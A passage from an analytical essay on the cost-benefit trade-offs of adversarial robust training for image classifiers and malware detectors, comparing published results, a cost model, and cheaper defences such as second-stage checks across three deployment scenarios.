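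CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one, though all the ImageNet matches were exact. A developer would also choose a better-than-average model. The most robust ImageNet model was 78.80% accurate on ordinary images and 62.12% under attack. But a developer who didn't need robustness could choose any design, and the best ordinary model reached 91%.

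As methods have improved, robust models have given up less accuracy on ordinary images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) retested robust models on 1,000 ImageNet images, including two versions of the Swin-B network. The 2022 version scored 75.3% on ordinary images and 38.8% under attack, while the 2024 version scored 79.1% and 53.1%.

The training method can also determine whether a developer gets any robustness for an acceptable loss of performance. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) studied two models that recognise where a photograph was taken. With the loss limited to 5 points, plain robust training produced no usable version of either model. The paper's method reached 47.3% and 55.3% under attack, with losses of 4.6 and 4.7 points. Plain robust training overtook it only at losses of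 13 to 14 points.

These tests all involve images, and the results for malware detectors are less uniform. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) attacked a Windows detector designed to adapt as malware changes. One attack, MalGuise, inserts harmless instructions into a working program and reroutes the program's calls through them, using the detector's scores to decide where. It got past the undefended detector only 13% of the time, so assuming that every attack succeeds was far too pessimistic here.

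Training on recent malware altered by MalGuise reduced the attack's success rate to 5.1%, and detection of unaltered malware stayed about as good as before. Altering the older training samples as well lowered the success rate to 3.2%, but detection fell by 32% to 44% and training took 76.8 times as long. In the first version, $g$ is 7.9 points. With $p=1\%$ and $r=100$, the vendor could accept losing about 8 points of accuracy, compared with 47.7 under Raff and colleagues' assumptions. The first version is easily within that limit because it lost so little, while the second looks like a very poor trade-off.

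The benefit also covers only the attack used in training. Li and colleagues found that detectors trained against MalGuise remained fully vulnerable to PGD, and detectors trained against PGD had no protection from MalGuise. A vendor would probably care more about MalGuise, because PGD changed the detector's numerical features directly and the altered features may not correspond to any working program. But a vendor that trains against MalGuise can't count on the same protection if attackers switch methods.

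A few results suggest that the loss of accuracy from robust training can be small or even negative. *REPLICANT* (2026) reports that robust training made malware classifiers worse at first, but as malware changed, it improved their average performance over time in four of seven cases. *RoMA* (2025), which attributes malware to its source, outperformed its competitors both on unaltered files and under attack. If $z$ is negative, robust training is worthwhile even with no attackers, provided that the gain covers the cost of training.

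### When attackers respond to weakness

The least realistic assumption in the cost model is that $p$ stays fixed, because a known weakness attracts more attacks.

Suppose the vendor's ordinary model is 95% accurate, robust training would lower accuracy by 5 points, and an attack error does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one. The break-even attack rate is then about 0.55%. The vendor measures a rate of 0.1% and sensibly decides against robust training. Then someone finds a cheap, repeatable attack, and the attack rate doubles each week. The table gives the total harm per million files, measured in ordinary errors.

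| Week | Attack rate | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 59,950 | 100,900 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 89,800 | 103,600 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 129,600 | 107,200 |
| 6 | 6.4% | 686,800 | 157,600 |

By week 3 the vendor's decision is wrong, and by week 6 the ordinary model costs more than four times as much as the robust one. A quick repair could stop the growth if the vendor notices the attack and the repair also covers close variants. A vendor that needs two months to build and test a robust model has to decide before the attack appears.

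Raff and colleagues recommend that companies estimate $p$ by having experts label a random sample of inputs. If an audit of 300 files finds no attacks, the company can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. However, the audit only measures the past rate, which may be misleading. A vendor with a robust model may see few attacks because attackers have given up, and they might come back if the vendor returned to the ordinary model because attacks seemed rare.

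Raff and colleagues estimate that an average company has about zero chance of facing a white-box evasion attack, and they say this figure is their own judgement. But their review also counts the bypass of Cylance's antivirus product as such an attack. An average across companies is a poor guide to the risk for a vendor whose product anyone can buy and take apart.

Private testing also undermines the cost model's assumption that the robust model fails on attacks only as often as on ordinary inputs. An attacker with a private copy of the model discards the files that fail and releases only those that work, so every released file fools the model, whether or not it is robust. Robust training can then help only by making such files harder to find, so that fewer attackers try. This benefit comes entirely from a change in $p$, which the cost model holds fixed.

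This benefit can still be large. If robust training cut attacks from 1% of files to 0.5%, and every attack succeeded, it would be worth losing up to 5 points of accuracy at $r=10$. But the MalGuise defence is unlikely to deter that many attacks. An attacker needs to try about eight malicious programs on average to get one through at a success rate of 13%, and about 20 at 5.1%. An attacker working on their own computer may hardly notice the difference. A vendor choosing a defence for a shipped product should therefore measure how much work it takes to find one successful file, as well as the average success rate.

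### Cheaper measures

A vendor weighing the cost of robust training should also consider other ways of stopping attacks. Raff and colleagues suggest adding rules written by people, provided the rules are hard to get round. For example, Gmail refuses to deliver files ending in ".exe". A vendor can also send some files to a different system for a second check.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the vendor sends 5% of files to a second check, including all the attacks. The check catches 80% of the attacks that got past the model. Each check, including any false alarm it raises, costs a twenty-fifth as much as an ordinary error. The other figures are as before, with 1% of files being attacks and $r=10$.

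| Defence | Total cost per 1,000 files, in ordinary errors |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model alone | 149.5 |
| Robust model alone | 109 |
| Ordinary model with second check | 71.5 |
| Robust model with second check | 103 |

Either defence is worth having on its own. But once the second check is in place, adding robust training makes the system worse, because few attacks are left for it to stop and it still raises the ordinary error rate by 5 points. A vendor should therefore compare robust training with the best system it could build without it, which may be much better than the undefended model.

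The second check loses its advantage over robust training if attackers adapt and it then catches fewer than about 43% of attacks. It also fails if attackers can keep their files out of the 5% it examines. Nasr and colleagues explain that advanced malware scanners are too slow and expensive to run on every file, and their attack on Gmail worked by getting a file sent to the wrong scanner. A safer rule for choosing files would use something the attacker can't easily fake, such as whether the vendor has seen the same file before.

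Human review is harder to scale. Li and colleagues point out that labelling new malware requires either an expert to take the program apart or a long run in a sandbox. If an expert needs half an hour per file and works eight hours a day, reviewing 1% of a million daily files would take 625 experts. A one-off audit of 300 files would take one expert about 19 days. People are therefore better suited to audits and disputed cases than to routine filtering.

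There are also cheaper ways to harden the model itself. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) describes a defence that works partly by reducing the precision of input values. Attacks succeeded 34.4% of the time, compared with 28.6% after robust training, but the system caught 93.0% of malware instead of 91.8%. The preprint estimates that this defence saves $401,000 a year compared with robust training, though the figure depends on the size of the deployment.

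### The three deployments

Robust training is easiest to justify for the shipped detector, because one file that an attacker has tested privately can fool every customer's copy, which makes $r$ large. The vendor should still start with a second check on its own servers for files it has never seen, since attackers can't copy that system. This check can't protect customers who are offline, and it may be too slow for a program that someone wants to open at once. In those cases the protection has to be in the shipped model. The vendor should use robust training there if tests show that it makes files that fool the detector much harder to find.

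The metered service can run the second check on any file without revealing which files it has checked. It can also delay an answer or ask a customer for identification. Robust training is worth considering only for the attacks that remain after these measures. But if the service uses the same model as the shipped product, the vendor can't assume a low $p$ just because few customers seem to be searching for mistakes.

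For the internal detector, $p$ is zero and so is the limit on $z$, so robust training isn't worthwhile if it reduces accuracy at all. The vendor might still use a method like the one in *REPLICANT* if it kept the model useful for longer as programs changed. If outsiders can edit a library that goes into the vendor's programs, $p$ is above zero, but reviewing changes to that library would probably cost much less than retraining the detector.
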